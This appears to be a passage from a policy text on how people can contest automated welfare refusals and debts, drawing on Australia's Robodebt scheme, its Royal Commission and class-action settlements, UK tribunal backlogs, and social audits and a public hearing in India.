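Software may refuse more people in a day than an office could interview in a year. A million reviews a month, as in the South African example, would occupy about 1,900 full-time reviewers if each review took 15 minutes and each reviewer had 130 hours a month for them. Hour-long hearings would require about 7,700 reviewers. Few agencies could hire that many people, and reviewers who were rushed would probably just approve the software's decisions.

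But an agency only has to review the refusals people contest. If 10 per cent appeal, about 190 reviewers are enough. If they settle most cases in a 15-minute call and give a fifth a further hour-long hearing, the number rises to about 350, working 45,000 hours a month. That is a large office, but a feasible one for a programme that handles millions of applications.

This answer depends on most people not appealing, and some fail to appeal only because they cannot read the letter or reach the office. If better notices and phone lines raised the appeal rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the agency would need about 1,000 reviewers instead of 350. An agency that budgets for the current number of appeals therefore has a reason not to make appealing easier.

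British tribunals have been receiving social security appeals faster than they can close them. Tribunals exist to settle disputes with the state more quickly and accessibly than courts, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) explains. But from January to March 2026 they received 45,000 social security appeals and closed 28,000, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). More than 100,000 cases were waiting. Clearing them at that pace would take nearly 11 months, even without new appeals. In the next quarter the tribunals closed 9 per cent more cases than a year earlier, but new appeals had risen by 55 per cent.

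An agency can also reduce such a queue without hiring reviewers. When a reviewer finds a fault in a database, the agency can correct all the affected refusals together. It can also prevent further refusals by removing their cause. For example, a question about gifts on the application form would take each applicant a few seconds and save 15 minutes of review whenever the answer explains a deposit.

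### Choosing which cases to review first

An agency can also direct its reviewers to the refusals most likely to be wrong. Simple fixed rules would find many of them. When the income limit is 600, a refusal for an income of 650 deserves more attention than one for an income of 6,000. So does a refusal based on a two-year-old employment record or on conflicting records in two databases. A learned model could combine these signs into a score. A language model could compare the recording of a phone call with the file and flag, for example, that the caller has explained the deposit that caused the refusal.

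Suppose that 50,000 of the million refusals are wrongful and that 15,000 of these people appeal. The other 35,000 are among the 900,000 refusals that nobody contested. If reviewers checked 50,000 of those at random, they would come across about 1,900 of the wrongful ones. If software picked out the 50,000 most suspicious cases and these included a quarter of the 35,000, reviewers would come across 8,750. Either way, the extra work would occupy about 96 reviewers. These numbers are invented, but they show why sorting is valuable for people with low literacy, who may never appeal.

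Using a model to prioritize cases for human review can also disadvantage poor readers, because a model trained on past reversals learns mostly from people who managed to appeal. If poor readers rarely appealed, their wrongful refusals are recorded in the training data as correct, and the model will give similar cases a low priority. The agency should therefore reserve part of its review capacity for a random sample of cases, talk to the people affected, and use the results to check whether the scores miss wrongful refusals in particular groups.

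Sorting on paper has a further weakness, because a case that depends on what someone would say can look hopeless in the file. During the pandemic, British benefit tribunals introduced a paper-based sorting procedure for appeals, and JUSTICE's working party recommended against keeping it. A ranking should affect how soon people who appeal get a review, but never whether they get one. Reviewers should not see the score, because a label such as "error unlikely" would encourage them to defer, as the radiologists did.

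AI could take over more of the work if the agency let it reverse refusals but allowed only human reviewers to confirm a disputed one. For example, software might reverse a refusal on its own when an employer's updated record shows that the job had ended. People would then get easy corrections within days, and reviewers would have more time to talk to the rest. Fraudsters would look for objections that the software accepts, so the agency would also have to check a sample of the reversals.

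## Who must prove the error, and who pays meanwhile

A reviewer who hears both sides may still not know who is right. For example, a tax record lists June earnings for a man who denies them, and the employer has gone out of business. The result then depends on the burden of proof, which is one side's duty to prove that the decision was right or wrong. If the man has the burden, he loses because he can't prove that he earned nothing, and if the agency has it, the agency loses because its only evidence is a record it can't confirm.

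Under interim protection, a payment continues, or the agency stops collecting a disputed debt, until the dispute is decided. This determines who bears the cost of waiting. Without it, a person who wins after six months has gone without the money all that time.

Both rules matter most to people who can't readily produce documents. Someone who reads poorly may not know which papers to keep, and has to ask for help to request copies from an old employer. It is especially hard to document something that did not happen. For example, nobody issues a payslip for a fortnight without work.

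### Averaging a year's income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, put the burden of proof on welfare recipients. It matched databases and applied fixed rules, without machine learning:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that a person had declared to the welfare agency.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
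3. If the person did not answer, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the reported income evenly among the fortnights of the period, which was often a whole year.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software counted an overpayment and raised a debt.

By law, however, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The software calculates

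26,000 / 26 = 1,000

and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefit. Suppose also, with invented rules, that the full benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. At an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$200, so the software finds an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights. The debt is A$5,200, and a 10 per cent penalty brings it to A$5,720.

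Every record is accurate and she owes nothing, but if she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned A$26,000 that year, she still gets the debt. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### Having to disprove a debt

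Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Robodebt moved this work to the recipients, according to the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023 (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

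The agency asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people were embarrassed to tell an old employer that they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance section's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The agency had the power to demand payslips and bank statements itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice*.

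The agency treated a person's failure to respond as proof of the debt. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the agency could expect most debts to be based on averaging. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

Deanna Amato's case shows that this silence proved little. The agency sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived and never spoke to her. She was no longer on benefits and had no duty to update her address. She first heard of her debt of A$2,754 when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The software would not have distinguished her from a person who received the letters but could not read them.

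In total, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Why individual appeals changed so little

The tribunal cancelled some debts on appeal because averaging income could not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The agency corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so others with the same kind of debt could not learn that the argument had worked.

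The agency used a similar tactic in the Federal Court in 2019. When a woman named Masterton brought a case, it recalculated her debt from other evidence in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend averaging. Amato's case brought a concession in November 2019. According to Victoria Legal Aid, her lawyers had argued that the government could have asked her employer for information before raising the debt. The Canberra Times reported that the judge, with both sides' consent, declared the debt invalid because there was "no probative material" for assuming she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Amato had already got her refund back and now received A$92 in interest.

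The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They include publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, giving independent experts access to the rules that automated systems apply, and letting people deal with the agency online, in person or by phone.

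### The case for making the agency prove it

Appealing is hardest for people who struggle to read or get online, whereas the agency has staff, records and the legal power to obtain more records. The agency can also correct a software fault in every affected case at once. It therefore makes sense to require the agency to prove its case before it takes money away, and to correct errors without waiting for people to complain.

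Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 were overpaid and 600 owe nothing. If the people flagged have to prove their earnings, the half of the 600 who keep good records would have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and the other half a 20 per cent chance. If the agency has to prove the debts instead, it would obtain payroll records in 70 per cent of all cases.

| Who must prove the case | False debts, people with good records | False debts, people with poor records | Real overpayments missed |
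|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | 60 | 240 | 0 |
| The agency | 0 | 0 | 120 |

When recipients have the burden of proof, people with poor records get four-fifths of the false debts. Moving the burden to the agency removes those debts but leaves 120 overpayments uncollected. Taxpayers share that loss, whereas each false debt falls on one household. The agency can reduce the loss by getting better payroll data.

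However, the agency cannot know everything. In the case of the woman with the funeral money, a bank record shows that 200 arrived but not why. A fair rule would require the agency to prove the deposit and the woman to say what it was for. Her spoken account, and perhaps a call to her sister, should then be enough unless the agency has evidence against it.

First applications are different, because a grant applicant normally has to show that they qualify. But if the agency refuses because of a database record, it should have to confirm that record once the applicant disputes it. South Africa's credit law already requires this of credit bureaus.

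### Fraud, cost and money that people do owe

If agencies had to prove the error, some dishonest people would ignore every letter and keep money they should not have received, but the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule. An agency with the burden of proof can still investigate a suspicious case by asking employers and banks, and loses only the option of treating an unanswered letter as an admission.

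Robodebt's expected savings depended on avoiding the staff time that investigations take. The plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and save A$1.1 billion before costs. If one enquiry to an employer cost A$60, an invented figure, making one for every case would have cost A$52 million, less than 5 per cent of the expected savings. Difficult cases would cost more, and the savings forecast was too high. An agency could start with the largest discrepancies, as Australia's did before 2015, and not pursue debts that would cost more to investigate than they would bring in.

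Robodebt also had staff costs, because its online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

The objection about overpayments is stronger, because many people had received too much. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 202,000 of the 648,000 people covered by the Robodebt class action had debts that the agency had calculated from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Asking recipients for evidence therefore uncovered overpayments that the agency might have missed on its own.

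A suspected debt is a good reason to ask the recipient for information, but not to treat silence as proof. In Australia's Robodebt case, Justice Bernard Murphy called it fundamental that a state have a proper legal basis before it demands money. He added that many recipients were "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" the debts. If a debt is real, the agency can agree to instalments that leave the person enough to live on.

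### Payment while a dispute is open

*Goldberg v. Kelly* requires a hearing before welfare payments stop, and Medicaid has a related rule. A state generally has to give at least ten days' notice before it ends someone's coverage. If the person asks for a hearing before the end date, coverage continues until the decision. A person who reads the notice on the eleventh day may lose this protection. The state can also try to recover the cost of that continued coverage from someone who loses the hearing, which may frighten people with good cases out of asking for one.

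The price of continuing a payment depends largely on how fast the agency decides. Suppose 1,000 people dispute the end of a monthly payment of 400, decisions take three months, and 400 people win. The agency pays out 1.2 million in the meantime:

- 480,000 goes to the people who win, and the agency owed them this anyway.
- 720,000 goes to the people who lose. If the agency recovers a third of it, the net cost is 480,000.

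If decisions took one month, the net cost would be 160,000. Interim protection therefore gives the agency a financial reason to decide quickly. Without it, delay saves the agency money, at least for a while, at the expense of the people waiting.

Pausing debt collection is usually cheaper, because the agency pays out nothing new. If it waits six months to collect A$4,000, it loses A$80 at 4 per cent annual interest and risks the person becoming unable to pay. The Royal Commission recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it.

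That would not have been enough for Amato, who could not dispute a debt she had never heard of. The Commission also recommended giving people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before recovery begins. For someone who cannot read, that should mean the agency takes nothing until it has spoken to them or seriously tried to, and that a spoken objection stops collection. A payment should also continue automatically after an objection. People who objected honestly and lost should repay in small instalments or not at all.

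First-time applicants have no payment to continue, but an agency could pay them provisionally if a review takes longer than, say, a month. This would cost more per correct payment than continuing existing benefits if a smaller share of applicants than of existing recipients turned out to qualify.

### What the class action paid automatically

A class action is a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Lawyers started one over Robodebt in November 2019. In May 2020, after being advised that it was bound to lose part of the case, the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. By the time the two sides settled, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94 per cent of what it had collected. Officials identified the affected debts, so people did not have to prove each one wrong.

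The Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement in June 2021. The settlement added A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. After the lawyers' main fee, this left at most about A$263 each for some 394,000 people. They did not have to register, but the government needed their current bank details. The court also declared debts invalid if they relied on averaged tax data alone.

The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them to reopen the case, alleging that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. This led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, but the court awarded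 A$35 million of that to the company that funded the case. The rest of the settlement covers legal and administrative costs.

| Person's situation | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid some or all of a debt that relied on averaging | A share | A$1,750 without evidence |
| Had such a debt but never repaid any of it | Nothing | A$1,000 with proof of a loss |
| Had such a debt, which the agency recalculated, and had repaid more than they owed | A share | A$1,750 without evidence |
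| Had such a debt, which the agency recalculated, and had not repaid more than they owed | Nothing | A$1,000 with proof of a loss |
| Had a debt that the agency calculated only from information they supplied | Nothing | Nothing |

People who qualify for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment. They may receive much more, for example up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but must supply evidence. One person objected that victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time and so had no medical records. The judge, Jonathan Beach, expected the administrators to "adopt a sensible approach" to missing documents. Relatives and others close to someone whose death was linked to a Robodebt can also claim, but only through an individual assessment.

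The second settlement also required everyone to register. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people who did not register by 6 March 2026 could not claim compensation, although the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. The judge put the registration rate at around 34.4 per cent and thought some people may not have registered because they struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. He still considered registration justified because the new settlement was more complex.

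This rate is not directly comparable with the 94 per cent of refunds, which measures money rather than people. Still, the government already had a list of people who had repaid invalid debts. They could claim A$1,750 without evidence, so the government could have offered them that sum without requiring them to register. Any compensation left over returns to the government. Telangana's re-check of cancelled ration cards also missed families who did not apply.

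Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones. Recipients owe no tax on the money and need not report it as income, following a government promise reported in AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. They must still understand and complete another form to report changes in their savings that could affect a benefit.

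Someone also has to pay for a class action. The first Robodebt case went ahead because a law firm worked without a guaranteed fee, and the judge accepted that the second might never have happened without its funder. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder had asked for A$71.25 million and is appealing over its payout. Where courts do not allow class actions, campaigners can challenge a rule itself, as they did over South Africa's grant.

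### An ombudsman who was misled

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates public bodies, sometimes without a complaint. This could suit people who cannot write an appeal, because one inquiry can examine a whole scheme without charging them.

Australia's ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017 and asked whether averaging was legal. The social services department supplied new in-house advice supporting it and held back the contrary advice from 2014. When the ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over with a false explanation. His April 2017 report criticised technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

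A weak inquiry can be worse than none for people contesting a debt. The Royal Commission recommended legally requiring agencies to help the ombudsman and giving the ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. An ombudsman could also check a sample of debts against payslips from employers, which would have exposed the false debts without any legal advice.

### Social audits in India

In a social audit, residents and trained auditors compare official records with what happened. For India's rural jobs programme, auditors go house to house and ask, for example, whether a man worked the 12 days the register shows he was paid for. They then read out the findings at a public meeting with officials present. People who cannot read can take part fully, and nobody has to file an individual complaint first.

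Yamini Aiyar and Salimah Samji found that workers in Andhra Pradesh knew more about the programme after an audit. In a 2014 study comparing successive audits in the same state, the economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen found that the audits uncovered many irregularities but did not clearly reduce them. Cheating over wages declined somewhat, but irregularities over building materials, which villagers find harder to check, increased. Few officials faced serious punishment, and most of the missing money had not been recovered.

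These results concern theft and false records more than wrongful refusals by software. The method should work well when the question is whether a person exists, is a widow or received her grain, since neighbours know the answer. It would work less well for checking the income of a family that keeps its finances private, and a public meeting could expose that family to gossip.

### The hearing in Latehar

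A public hearing in Latehar district, Jharkhand, shows what people can prove without documents. Activists organised it for the Parhaiya, an Indigenous community, about a month after a survey in November 2018. The journalist Yadav covered it for Scroll.in.

The activists had surveyed 324 Parhaiya households in 15 villages (Firstpost gives the number as 325). Nearly 43 per cent had missed meals in the previous three months because there was no food at home. Forty-two per cent had run into problems with Aadhaar, such as data entry errors, failed fingerprint checks or incomplete identity checks at distant banks, and 36 per cent were not on any pension list. These problems were too common to be isolated mistakes, but the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the hunger Aadhaar caused.

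The Wire reports that these families are entitled to 35 kilograms of subsidised rice a month. Nearly a dozen women said they received only 30 or 31. Their dealer measured the rice in two tins, so people at the hearing filled the tins and weighed them in front of the officials. The scale showed 31 kilograms. One woman said the dealer had given her the full 35 for the first time the day before, after the surveyors had visited.

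An official also admitted that in 2017 Jharkhand had stopped rations for people without a linked Aadhaar number, and that it had not followed a later central government instruction to end this practice. A single family at a ration office could hardly have obtained that admission. Officials promised to investigate the missing grain and hold camps to issue ration cards and Aadhaar numbers, but they offered no alternative for people whose fingerprint checks fail.

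They also promised families at least two months' worth of the rations they had lost. One elderly couple, Jirua Parhaian and Dhaneshwar Parhaiya, said their card had been cut off without explanation three years earlier. If they were entitled to 35 kilograms a month throughout, they had lost 1,260 kilograms, and two months' compensation would be 70 kilograms. The official did not know what would happen to people who had lost more.

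The hearing could establish for everyone at once that a rule was faulty and that people had received short measure, but the amount owed to each family depended on when its rations had stopped. The food department could calculate this from its own records of deleted cards and missing sales. If it leaves the calculation to the families, each one needs to know the date its rations stopped, have a document to prove it, and probably find someone to help.

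Someone also has to check whether officials keep their promises. Counterview (2021) reports that at a pension hearing in February 2021 in Chaibasa, another town in Jharkhand, Jean Drèze asked officials for a deadline and they named 10 March. To check such a promise, organisers could list each person's name and the amount due, then read out the list at a second hearing after the deadline.
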